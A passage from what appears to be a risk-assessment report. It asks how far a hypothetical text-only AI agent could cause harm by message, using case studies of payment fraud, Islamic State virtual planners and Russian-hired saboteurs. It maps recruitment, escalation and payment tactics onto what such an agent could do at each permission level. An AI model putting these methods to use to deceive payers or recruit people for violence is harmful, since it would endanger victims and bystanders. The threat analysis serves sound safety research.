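Prosecutors did not describe the companies' internal checks, but some common ones would have failed. An employee who looked up the invoice would have found a real debt. A bank that compared the account name with the supplier's would have found a match, because Rimasauskas had copied it. But a call to a known contact at Quanta would probably have exposed the fraud.

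Lithuanian police arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in 2019 an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. Executives at both companies said they had recovered most of the money, according to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*. If the restitution equals the amount still missing, the companies had recovered nearly four-fifths of the stolen money.

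A text-only agent could have written the emails, given a suitable address to send them from. But it would have needed a person willing to register the company, open the accounts and hand forged papers to a bank, as Rimasauskas did, and to run the same risk of prison.

### Heartland Tri-State Bank

Heartland Tri-State Bank, in the Kansas farming town of Elkhart (population about 2,000), had $139 million in assets. In 2023 its chief executive, Shan Hanes (BankBeat, 2024), fell for what appears to have been a romance-baiting investment scam. He paid the scammers with the bank's money, and the bank collapsed.

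The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), by the US central bank's internal watchdog, describes how this happened. By January 2023 Hanes was making small cryptocurrency transactions through another bank, some apparently with his own money, and the sums grew over the following months. Between 30 May and 7 July he had Heartland send ten wire transfers totalling $47.1 million, each between $1.4 million and $10.3 million, to a cryptocurrency wallet in his own name. He then passed the money to accounts that bank supervisors believed the scammers controlled. When the supervisors interviewed him, he gave them screenshots of messages and supposed account statements, but they found his explanations made little sense.

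Heartland had only $13.7 million in capital, less than a third of what Hanes was deceived into sending. It covered the transfers by drawing about $24 million from its credit lines at another bank and borrowing about $21 million from a federal home loan bank, a type of lender it had not used in the previous three years.

The bank had several controls that might have stopped him:

- **A second approver.** Each transfer needed more than one employee, and the staff followed this rule. But the people who approved the transfers worked for Hanes.
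- **A daily limit.** Three of the first seven transfers exceeded the limit of $5 million per sender. On 24 June the board lowered the limit to $3 million, and the last three transfers all exceeded that.
- **Reports of suspicious activity.** The requests named a cryptocurrency platform as the recipient, which was odd for a bank that mostly lent to farmers. But the chief financial officer, who was also responsible for filing such reports, approved transfers and did not file one until 24 July.
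- **Outside supervision.** Examiners had judged the bank's controls adequate in 2022. All ten transfers fell between the dates on which the bank had to report its finances to regulators.

The watchdog thinks that employees were reluctant to question Hanes because he dominated the bank and was prominent in the town. He had worked at Heartland and its predecessor for about 30 years and was one of the larger shareholders in Heartland's parent company. The watchdog suggests that a rule requiring employees to refer any transfer above the limit to the board might have prevented the loss.

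The chief financial officer alerted the Federal Reserve on 21 July, and Kansas regulators closed the bank a week later. Its failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $54 million. The scammers had split the money among many cryptocurrency addresses, and an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that police might be able to freeze and recover $8 million to $12 million of it. In August 2024 a judge sentenced Hanes to more than 24 years in prison.

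These scammers needed less besides text than Rimasauskas did. They needed cryptocurrency accounts, a way to launder the proceeds and probably a fake trading site. They didn't need a company, a bank account or forged papers, because Hanes handled the banking for them. They also didn't have to persuade his staff, because Hanes used his authority as chief executive to get them to comply.

### Other large payment frauds

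Companies and police have disclosed many other frauds in which someone with access to an organisation's money followed false instructions. Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment, and Orion, which makes carbon black, reported theirs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, announced its loss to investors. Details of the Pathé case come from a Dutch court judgment, details of the Singapore case from INTERPOL, and details of the Oregon case from the FBI. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes the trading company's case.

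| Victim | Amount | Channel | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquiti, 2015 | $46.7 million | Requests from people posing as employees | $8.1 million recovered and $6.8 million frozen when the company disclosed the fraud |
| FACC, 2016 | €52.8 million | Emails posing as the chief executive | €10.9 million blocked |
| Pathé's Dutch cinema business, 2018 | €19.2 million | Emails posing as the head of the French parent company | None known |
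| Commodity firm in Singapore, 2024 | $42.3 million | Email posing as a supplier | More than $41 million |
| Orion, 2024 | About $60 million | Not disclosed | The figure is what was still missing at disclosure |
| Trading company in Hong Kong, 2024 | Nearly HK$4 million ($0.5 million) | WhatsApp message, then a fake video call | None reported by June 2024 |
| City government in Oregon, 2025 | More than $6 million | False payment instructions | Payment recalled by the bank |

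The Singapore firm recovered all but about $1 million of the $42 million stolen from it because it noticed the fraud quickly. It paid on 19 July 2024, after receiving an email from an address almost identical to its supplier's, and discovered the fraud four days later when the real supplier said it had not been paid. Police had most of the money frozen in Timor-Leste within another two days.

At Pathé, the emails described a secret purchase of a company in Dubai. They deceived both the managing director and the finance chief, so involving a second senior person did not stop the payments.

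### Two thefts that needed more than text

The engineering firm Arup lost about HK$200 million ($25 million) in January 2024. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and described a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over the course of a week.

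The people on the call were deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI. Hong Kong police believe the fraudsters made them from public video and audio of the real finance chief. The video was recorded in advance, so the fraudsters could not hold a conversation in it. They gave their instructions, found an excuse to end the meeting and sent the remaining orders by instant message. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that they also contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls.

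Most of the instructions in the Arup case could therefore have come from a text-only agent, but the video was probably decisive. Police said at the time that the employee had suspected the first message was a fraud, but dismissed the doubts after seeing familiar faces on the call. The criminals also used false signatures, according to Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025), and had five bank accounts ready.

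Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). No one broke into the company's computers. Greig later used free software to make a live deepfake of himself, which took about 45 minutes and was unconvincing. The tools have improved since, and an agent that found a willing helper would not need that person to have much technical skill. Arup put the total cost, including associated expenses, at £25.4 million and has not announced recovering any of the money.

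The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was about 250 times as large as Arup's loss, and depended much more on breaking into computers. Attackers took about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) sets out the steps in the exchange's own account:

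1. In June, an employee who developed Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found out and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
2. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed for what seemed to be a real position and met the "chief executive" of an invented company online. The engineer then downloaded code that contained malicious software.
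3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a program that withdrew the money.

The first withdrawals drained 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. Unauthorised transfers continued for almost four hours, partly because Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the attackers' permissions.

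By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026) reports that Binance had by then replaced 98 per cent of the missing assets. Binance used its own funds, which protected customers but recovered nothing from the thieves.

A text-only agent could have offered the engineer a job and arranged an interview, although a person would have had to appear as the chief executive. It might also have written the malicious code and persuaded the engineer to run it, but it could not have operated the infected computer. The thieves did not have to persuade anyone at Binance to approve a $6.3 billion payment, and it is hard to imagine a message that would have done so. The largest theft in which people knowingly authorised the payments, from Google and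 Facebook, was about one-fiftieth as large and took two years.

### What the largest cases share

Of the biggest thefts, Arup comes closest to combining one person with sole authority to pay, a tight deadline and a demand for secrecy. One employee authorised the transfers within a week for a transaction that was supposed to be secret. The Pathé emails also demanded secrecy, but they deceived two senior people. At Heartland, other employees had to approve each transfer, though Hanes's position made their approval close to a formality. Prosecutors did not mention urgency or secrecy in the Google and Facebook case, where the emails worked because they looked like routine business.

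In the Google and Facebook, Heartland and Arup thefts, the person who ordered the payments could also release very large sums without anyone independent checking the reason for them. The thieves took the money in several payments, so each success made the next request look more normal, and nobody noticed in time. These cases partly support the prediction that a theft can be as large as the sum the deceived person can release. A second approver offers little protection if that person relies on the same false story or works for the person who believes it. Banks and police sometimes recovered most of the money, as they did for the Singapore firm.

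We can't infer from these cases how often such attempts succeed. They are public because the losses were large enough to reach a court, a regulator or the news, while an email that a clerk deletes leaves no such record. Arup says criminals attack it regularly and that one attempt succeeded in January 2024, but it gives no count of the failures. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. This count doesn't establish a success rate below 2 per cent, because the 57 may range from a single suspicious message to a serious break-in, and Binance could not count attempts it never noticed.

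The same problem affects the search for common features. Demands for secrecy may be just as frequent in the emails that fail, in which case they would not explain why some succeed. The sample may also miss the most successful thieves if their victims kept quiet or never discovered the loss.

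## Terrorist attacks directed by message

The employees who paid Rimasauskas's invoices thought they were doing their jobs, but a terrorist nearly always knows what the act is for. Anyone directing an attack by message must therefore find someone willing to hurt people, or make someone willing. From about 2014, members of Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that then held large parts of Syria and Iraq, tried to recruit and direct sympathisers abroad by message, most of whom they had never met. Researchers call these members virtual planners, virtual entrepreneurs or cybercoaches. They are the nearest human equivalent of a text-only agent that wants to cause deaths, because they mostly supplied words.

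### What a virtual planner does

A planner first has to find a sympathiser. *ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) reports that IS assigned each planner a region that matched his nationality and languages. Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker, belonged to a group of about a dozen English speakers in Syria who wrote to IS supporters in the United States. Indian officials believe that another planner was in touch with more than 800 people in India. Some recruits approached planners themselves. Emanuel Lutchman, from Rochester, New York, found a planner's contact details in an IS document. A level 1 agent would have to rely on recruits like him, who make the first approach.

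The conversation then moves to a private, encrypted chat. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman argue that constant contact in such a chat can create the same social pressure as a cell that meets in person, because the planner can respond to each doubt as it comes up.

Next, the two settle on a target. In spring 2015 Munir Abdulkader, a 21-year-old in Ohio, wanted to travel to Syria. Hussain steered him towards an attack in the United States instead, suggesting that he kill a particular soldier and then attack a police station. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Reach of ISIS's Virtual Entrepreneurs into the United States*, report that Abdulkader relied heavily on Hussain, even asking him when the soldier would be home. Hussain also kept encouraging him. When Abdulkader wrote that he had loved his first visit to a shooting range, Hussain replied that next time he would be shooting unbelievers.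 The FBI arrested Abdulkader before he could attack anyone.

The planner's last task is to help IS claim the attack, usually by asking the attacker for a video pledging loyalty. An agent that only wanted to hurt people would not need the publicity, but recording a pledge may make it harder for the attacker to back out.

Rachid Kassim, a French member of IS, directed attacks in France, largely through a channel on the messaging app Telegram. Investigators linked him to a man who killed a police officer and the officer's partner at their home in June 2016, and to two teenagers who killed an 85-year-old priest in Normandy the following month. He may also have been behind more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities stopped that year. An American air strike killed him in February 2017.

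Kassim could change a plan when a recruit hesitated. On his orders, 23-year-old Sarah Hervouët wrote a will and farewell letters and recorded a pledge. She then no longer wanted to carry out the attack he had in mind, in which the police would have killed her, so Kassim put her in touch with other women who were planning an attack in Paris. Their attempt to set off a car bomb near Notre-Dame cathedral failed, and one of the women stabbed a police officer during the arrests.

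One of the Paris plotters, Inès Madani, had drawn in another, Ornella Gilligmann, by posing online as a male IS fighter. At their trial in 2019, the court was told that Gilligmann had fallen in love with the invented fighter. She joined the bomb plot partly for him, though she already sympathised with IS and Madani apparently also disguised her voice in calls.

### How many plots involved a planner

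Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens searched American court records up to March 2017 and found planners in 14 cases involving 19 people. Eight of these cases, involving 13 people, were plots to attack the United States. They made up 21 per cent of the 38 domestic plots and attacks that IS had inspired in three years. Most of the other six cases involved people who wanted to join IS abroad or help it in other ways.

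Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, also counted 38 IS-linked plots in Europe between 2014 and October 2016, 19 of which reportedly involved online instruction. They concluded that more terrorists were getting instructions online than before, but that it was too early to speak of a new paradigm in recruitment. Their case list describes only about 13 plots as involving online instruction, several of them only as "possible" or "likely" cases, and three of the 19 involved people who had already fought abroad.

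Neither count gives a compliance rate, because someone who refuses a planner usually commits no crime and never reaches a court. Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, from Minnesota, refused when Hussain and another planner asked him to carry out an attack, and his refusal became public because he later lied to investigators about the contact.

### Mueller's reply

The political scientist John Mueller reviewed these cases in 2017 and concluded that the planners had achieved very little. In one of his examples, a plot in India, planners in Syria spent 17 months urging the apparent leader of a small group of sympathisers to commit some act of violence. They arranged a weapons delivery, apparently with the help of local criminals, but it consisted of two rusty pistols and 20 unusable bullets. They also had bomb ingredients delivered and sent an instructional video, but the group could not make the explosive.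 The police, who had been tapping the group's phones, then arrested its members, who told them everything they knew.

The planners had completed the first three of the five steps from message to damage (contact, reply and belief). They also got people to act, including strangers who delivered weapons for them, but after 17 months the plot had harmed nobody.

Mueller thinks such failures are typical because a planner cannot vet, train or control someone he never meets. Lutchman was mentally ill, had attempted suicide several times and had no money. Another recruit was supposed to drive into a crowd but had no driving licence, so he attacked people with an axe instead. A handler who met his recruits might have noticed these problems.

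Mueller also argues that planners attract police attention. They and their recruits have to find each other in public before they can talk in private, and the FBI watches the same places for potential recruits. In five of the seven American plots he reviewed, informants or undercover agents were in contact with the plotters without the planners realising it.

| Plot | What the planner contributed | FBI informant or undercover agent in contact | Result |
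|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at a cartoon contest in Garland, Texas, 2015 | Encouragement; 109 messages with an overseas contact on the day | Yes | Police killed both gunmen; a guard was wounded |
| Plan to kill the contest's organiser, 2015 | Instructions on whom to kill | No | Officers killed one plotter and arrested two |
| New York, 2015 | Approval of an attack; request for a video | No, but an informant tipped off the FBI | A plotter stabbed an agent, whose body armour held |
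| Abdulkader, Ohio, 2015 | Target, plan and encouragement | Yes | Arrest |
| Justin Sullivan, North Carolina, 2015 | Encouragement; request for a video | Yes | Arrest |
| Lutchman, New York State, 2015 | Date, advice and encouragement | Yes, three | Arrest |
| Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, Virginia, 2016 | $700 and an introduction to an accomplice | Yes, the accomplice | Arrest |

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens list eight plots, and Mueller discusses all of them except that of Jalil Aziz in Pennsylvania. Aziz mainly promoted IS online and helped would-be fighters reach it, though police also found a backpack of weapons-related equipment in his home. The two analyses therefore rest on nearly the same evidence, but Mueller stresses how little came of the plots, while Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens stress how many of them the planners reached.

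Nobody except attackers died in the seven plots. Sullivan had murdered an elderly neighbour in December 2014, but no one has fully established why.

Mueller found three fatal attacks among the European plots that may have involved online instruction. They killed the priest, the two people in the police officer's home, and five people in and around Paris in January 2015. He accepts a substantial role for a planner only in the priest's murder. The gunman in the January 2015 attack had belonged to a jihadist network for more than a decade and probably needed little coaching. The attacks in Paris in November 2015, Brussels in March 2016 and Nice in July 2016, which together killed about 250 people, did not depend on coaching by message. IS had trained and sent the Paris and Brussels attackers, and no evidence had emerged that the Nice attacker was in contact with terrorists overseas.

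Mullins (2017), in *Lone-actor vs. Remote-Controlled Jihadi Terrorism*, reached a similar conclusion from a database of jihadist attacks in Western countries between January 2012 and March 2017. Remotely guided attackers killed slightly fewer people on average than lone attackers and independent groups. Attackers with training and support from a terrorist organisation killed far more, but the authorities stopped them most often.

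### How strong the reply is

The best answer to Mueller is that a failed plot doesn't always mean an incapable recruit. Jalloh looked harmless in 2016 because the planner had introduced him to an FBI informant. He served eight years in prison. In March 2026 he walked into a classroom at Old Dominion University in Virginia, asked whether it was a class for officer cadets, and opened fire, killing the instructor, according to ABC News' *Virginia university didn't know of student's conviction before campus shooting, report says* (2026). The attack shows that Jalloh could kill someone when no informant was involved, though ABC News mentions no planner in 2026, and the planner from 2016 had been dead for almost a decade.

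Informants can also make a plot look more serious than it is. Lutchman's three accomplices all worked for the FBI, and they gave him the $40 he needed for a machete and other supplies. An undercover agent had urged one of the Garland gunmen to "Tear up Texas" a few days before the shooting. Without the FBI's involvement, some of these men might have killed people and others might have done nothing.

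Mueller's point about skill also matters less when an attack requires almost no skill. In December 2016 Anis Amri drove a truck into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed 12 people. He had been in touch with IS members abroad before and during the attack, although he also knew extremists in Germany. In April 2017 Rakhmat Akilov killed five people with a truck in Stockholm after exchanging messages with IS supporters, and said he was following the group's orders. Mullins points out that Akilov could not build a working bomb, but the truck attack did not require one.

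About one victim died for every three of the 19 European and seven American plots, if all eight deaths in the three French attacks count. Adding Berlin and Stockholm raises the total to 25 deaths in 28 plots, but this exaggerates the rate because it adds two successful attacks without the plots that failed in the same months. In either case, the number of deaths per person contacted must be far lower.

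A low success rate is a bigger problem for human planners than it would be for an AI, because the 17 months they spent on the group in India left them less time for anyone else. Air strikes and arrests also removed five of the most influential planners in 2015 and 2016. A company or government can shut down an AI only after someone notices what it is doing.

However, planners had an authority that an AI would have to fake. Hussain's followers admired him because he had gone to Syria and joined IS, and Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens say he had an almost cult-like following. Some planners also knew their recruits' communities. An Australian planner and the people he allegedly directed in a 2015 plot were all linked to the same Islamic centre in Melbourne. Madani's case suggests that a stranger can fake some of this authority by inventing a fighter, at least with one person who wants to believe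 it.

### Teenagers, Islamic State Khorasan and Terrorgram

Many recent plotters are children. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy counted 42 people under 18 whom European police arrested in 2024 in connection with IS attacks, plots or propaganda. UN monitors reported that European authorities had broken up four cells of 25 minors who were connected online and in the final stages of preparing simultaneous attacks. In February 2025 Austrian police stopped a 14-year-old's alleged plan to attack a railway station in Vienna. Few of these plots have led to an attack, but in March 2024 a teenage boy stabbed and seriously wounded an Orthodox Jewish man in Zurich.

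Other young supporters often do the planner's work in these cases. In March 2024, police in France, Belgium and Switzerland arrested 11 teenagers from one closed chat group, some of whom were allegedly planning to attack a concert hall in Brussels. Supporters with no formal role in IS also run many of the channels that such teenagers follow. This could make the planner's role easier for a text-only agent, which would only have to pass as another teenager in the group rather than as a fighter in Syria. Police can also join such a group by posing as teenagers.

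Islamic State Khorasan, the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, has also directed people from a distance. Its attack on a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024 killed nearly 150 people. One suspect said in a filmed interrogation that he had been recruited through Telegram and promised money, and that people he didn't know had supplied the weapons. If his account is true, this is by far the deadliest attack in which direction by message played a large part. But the suspects showed signs of torture, so his statement is weak evidence. The attackers also still needed someone to provide the guns.

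White supremacists have also used the planner's methods. Terrorgram, a network of white supremacist channels on Telegram, published instructions for attacks and a list of targets, and celebrated past killers as saints. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two alleged leaders, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, with soliciting murder and hate crimes and conspiring to support terrorists. Humber pleaded guilty in 2025. Prosecutors tied the network to a 19-year-old who killed two people outside a gay bar in Bratislava in 2022, and to an 18-year-old who stabbed five people near a mosque in Turkey in 2024.

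### Persuading, prompting and training

A planner's messages could persuade someone with no interest in the cause, prompt a sympathiser to act, or make an attack more competent. The evidence for these effects differs greatly, but in case files, everything a planner writes tends to be treated as one influence on the attacker.

There is very little evidence that planners persuaded anyone who did not already support their cause. Abdulkader was supporting IS on Twitter months before he met Hussain. One of the Garland gunmen had tried to join a Somali jihadist group in 2009, before IS existed in its later form, and Jalloh had gone to Africa to look for IS before he wrote to a planner. These cases support the prediction that a stranger can rarely move people to act unless they are already willing. Terrorgram is a possible exception, because the Bratislava attacker had reportedly spent about three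 years in its online scene, starting at around 16, which is long enough to have changed his beliefs. But he may have joined because he already held them, and he was reading a whole community's messages rather than one person's.

There is better evidence that planners prompt sympathisers to act. Hussain persuaded Abdulkader to attack at home instead of travelling abroad. Lutchman's planner did the same by telling him that he had to prove himself before he could join IS in Libya. Mullins thinks that remote guidance almost certainly affects an attacker's willingness to act. But nobody can know whether these men would have attacked anyway, and Jalloh was already thinking about a mass shooting when he met the informant. In several cases, the planner's only clear contribution was to choose the time, place or victim. The number of people an agent could prompt would therefore depend on how many sympathisers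 it could find and how well it could gain their trust.

Planners have rarely made attacks more competent. Hussain sent a bomb-making manual to a British delivery driver, but the police arrested the man before he could use it. The main exception is a plot to bomb a flight from Sydney in July 2017. IS sent explosives and parts from Turkey to two brothers. A planner in Syria instructed them, and they built what the Australian police called a fully functioning device. They abandoned the attempt at the airport, and the police believe security staff would have found the bomb. A third brother was an IS commander in Syria, so the plotters had a reason to trust the planner. A text-only agent would have had to earn that trust by message and persuade somebody in Turkey to post the parts.

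## Sabotage and violence bought by message

Islamic State's planners depended on people who already supported the group. Russia's recent sabotage in Europe shows that a handler can also find people who will set fire to a building for money, whatever they think of the cause. Researchers use the term "disposable agents" for untrained people whom a state hires, usually online and for small sums, to carry out sabotage. Russia turned to them after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when European governments expelled Russian diplomats and left it with fewer intelligence officers there, according to *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. The paper draws on a workshop with police, researchers and investigative journalists in Warsaw in November 2025.

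### Who the agents are

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a joint record of sabotage in Europe that they attribute to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including plots that police stopped. Poland had the most, with 31, followed by France with 20. The acts range from graffiti on Islamic sites in London to explosives on a Polish railway line.

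The record also covers 172 perpetrators. About 95 per cent of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive. Only 26 people clearly supported the Kremlin, and most of those were also willing to take payment. Forty-four had a criminal record, and 11 were under 18. Handlers often began with a simple task for a very small payment, then offered harder tasks for more money, in some cases major arson or a bombing. Roughly 90 per cent of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person.

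The word "disposable" is also slightly misleading. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) analysed 145 such agents and found that more than a third took part in several operations and more than a quarter worked in several countries. They were typically men in their mid-thirties. Russian intelligence officers apparently used intermediaries and handlers above the agents to hide their own role, though some officers carelessly left direct links to the agents.

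The two datasets probably include many of the same people, so adding them together would count those people twice. Both leave out anyone who ignored an offer, agreed and then did nothing, or did the job and was never identified, so, like the court records on terrorism, they cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate.

### From a Telegram chat to a warehouse fire

*Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the judge's sentencing remarks at the Central Criminal Court, describes an arson attack in east London in March 2024 in which the order passed from one person to the next. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that the Russian state had brought under its direct control, commissioned the attack.

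Dylan Earl was a young cocaine dealer who lived with his parents in Leicestershire. In June 2023 he joined a pro-Wagner Telegram chat that had 47 other members. He was soon in touch with two anonymous accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, which offered him money for "missions". Wagner also posted at least eight notices on a Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers, inviting people in Europe to write to Privet Bot.

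The target was a pair of warehouses whose tenants shipped parcels to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and satellite equipment. On 20 March 2024 Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London. Reeves passed it to a friend, Nii Mensah, who brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena knew someone who could drive them. They bought petrol on the way, and shortly after 11.30 that night Rose lit the petrol while Mensah streamed the scene to Earl's phone.

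A lorry driver who was in his cab beside the warehouse tried to put the fire out. Sixty firefighters came, and people left their flats in a block five metres from the warehouse wall. Nobody was hurt. The judge put the damage at about £1.3 million.

Of the men involved in the arson, only Earl knew at the time that it was for Russia. Reeves said that someone online had told him the target was a "bad person". The men at the warehouse knew they were committing arson but did not know why anyone wanted the building burned, so they had one fewer possible reason to refuse.

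Mensah began asking for his money soon after the fire. Wagner apparently thought the work clumsy and refused to pay the full fee, but it gave Earl two more targets, a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair owned by Yevgeny Chichvarkin, an exiled critic of President Putin. Earl had someone film both premises and looked for people to burn or bomb them. He also discussed kidnapping Chichvarkin. Reeves, who by then knew who was behind the requests, asked Mensah to help again.

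According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*, local officers first investigated the fire. Counter-terrorism detectives took over when they learned that another warehouse belonging to the same company had burned in Madrid. They arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the London fire. The judge found that without the arrest, the group would very probably have carried out its plans in Mayfair. In October 2025 she sentenced Earl to 17 years, partly for the Mayfair plans and drug dealing, and Reeves to 12. The three men who went to the warehouse got between seven and nine years.

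ICCT classifies Earl's group as "believers", people who served Russia out of conviction. The judge, who had read Earl's messages, concluded that his main motive was greed and that his praise for Russia may have been role play. Her view is better supported, and the other arsonists could hardly have been motivated by support for Russia when they did not know it was involved. ICCT may therefore slightly overstate the number of ideological recruits.

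### What was paid and what was destroyed

Participants in RUSI's workshop said that recruiters offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera, and up to $10,000 for a murder or another serious crime. Recruiters often offered Ukrainians about a tenth of what they paid people in Western Europe. ICCT describes Russian-backed Telegram channels that posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle.

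The pay and the damage have not both been published for most of these acts, but they are known for the London fire and for one in Lithuania. In May 2024 Daniil Bardadim, a 17-year-old Ukrainian, attacked an IKEA store in Vilnius. Euronews (2025) reported that he and another person had agreed to burn and blow up shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia for €10,000 and a BMW. The Insider reports that he was never paid, whereas RUSI says he received a used vehicle but not the money.

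| | London warehouses | IKEA in Vilnius |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | £20,000 to Mensah and £8,000 to Reeves, by their own accounts | €10,000 and a BMW, for several attacks |
| Received | €5,000 in cryptocurrency, by Earl's account | A used vehicle or nothing |
| Damage | About £1.3 million | €485,519 |
| Damage per pound or euro promised | About £46 | About €49, leaving out the car |
| First arrest | After three weeks | After five days |
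| Time in custody | 7 to 17 years for five men, partly for other crimes | 3 years and 4 months for Bardadim |

If Wagner paid only Earl's €5,000, the London fire destroyed property worth about 300 times the fee. That fee excludes the handlers' wages and any money spent on failed jobs. The two fires are also unusual, since much of the recorded sabotage is graffiti or photography. The ratio depends more on the fire than on the recruiter, because anyone with a can of petrol can destroy a building worth far more than the petrol.

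The small sums show that a lack of money did not limit the damage. The handlers' harder task was to find people who could do the job and would risk years in prison for a few thousand pounds. Most of those in the London case were about 20. Asmena was effectively homeless, Mensah was off work with an injured leg, and Reeves wanted money for ketamine. An agent that could write to enough people would find others in similar trouble, but could not easily tell which of them would go through with it.

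### Gangs that hire by message

Criminal gangs use the same methods to buy violence, from assaults to murder. In April 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, set up the GRIMM taskforce to deal with what it calls violence as a service. Blackburn (2026) reports in *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* that police in the 11 participating countries made 280 arrests in the taskforce's first year, and that the taskforce identified more than 1,400 people linked to such violence. The taskforce also found more than 14,000 online accounts connected to the trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026).

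Europol divides the work into four roles, which Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts* describes:

- **Instigator.** Orders the crime and pays for it, usually from another country.
- **Recruiter.** Looks for someone to do it, often through encrypted messaging apps or gaming platforms.
- **Enabler.** Arranges the tools, contacts, transport and money.
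- **Perpetrator.** Carries out the attack, and is often a minor with no criminal record.

The London fire was organized in much the same way. The order came from the Wagner accounts, Earl and Reeves recruited, Mensah arranged the men and the car, and Rose lit the petrol. Splitting the work this way protects the person at the top, because an arrested perpetrator may know only the recruiter's username. Gangs in Sweden have a further reason to use children, because no one under 15 can be prosecuted there.

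GRIMM's figures count people and accounts, not attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how often an order leads to violence. The 1,400 people also include some who never hurt anyone themselves. Europol says that perpetrators increasingly know little about the intended victim or the surroundings, which puts bystanders at greater risk. Such recruits would be unreliable for a text-only agent that wanted one particular person dead, but if the agent wanted to cause harm of any kind, an attack on the wrong person would still do so.

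### Misfires, foiled plots and unsolved cases

An earlier version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC record covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that perpetrators carried out 89 of them and authorities foiled 21, or 19 per cent. By contrast, most of the American plots that involved an Islamic State planner ended in arrests before anyone was hurt.

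Part of this difference is probably real. Painting a slogan or lighting petrol takes little skill or preparation, and a recruit who has never shown any interest in Russia gives the police no reason to watch him. But a warehouse fire makes the news, while intelligence services may keep a foiled plot secret. The researchers therefore think the true number of foiled plots is significantly higher.

Attacks that are carried out can also fail. In September 2024 two men travelled from Spain to burn equipment at a Lithuanian manufacturer that supplies Ukraine, but failed to set it alight. ICCT describes another failed arson, this one of a house, after which the handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up railway track in eastern Poland to derail trains, and one train narrowly missed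 the broken section.

Police have stopped some of the more dangerous plots. In October 2025 Polish and Romanian authorities arrested three Ukrainians over a plan to burn down a courier company's building in Bucharest with parcels that would ignite. French police arrested four men the same month on suspicion of planning to kill the Russian dissident Vladimir Osechkin. Bardadim was carrying materials for another attack when police caught him on his way to Latvia, according to Polskie Radio.

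German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of attempted sabotage in 2025, but ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Police rarely identify the perpetrators, so some of the 320 may be ordinary vandalism and others may be Russian operations that nobody can prove. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'* points out that an arson attack can look like insurance fraud or gang crime at first, and that a recruit who doesn't know who the client is cannot name them.

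Links to Russia can also take years to emerge. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update, 29 dated from early 2025 or before. Counts for recent months are therefore too low, and a fall in them would not show that the campaign was fading.

RUSI argues that even failed attacks serve Russia, because they spread fear, use up police time and test how the authorities respond. This claim is hard to disprove, since nearly any outcome would count as a success. The evidence is stronger in some cases, such as the parcels from Lithuania that went off at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham in 2024. Cargo operators and aviation authorities tightened their security procedures afterwards, a lasting burden on top of the damage from the parcels.

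### How much a text-only agent could copy

The handlers did much, but not all, of their work in writing. The table shows which parts a text-only agent could do at each permission level.

| Part of the operation | What a text-only agent would need |
|---|---|
| Answering volunteers such as Earl | Level 1, if someone else advertises the account |
| Looking for recruits in chat groups | Level 2 |
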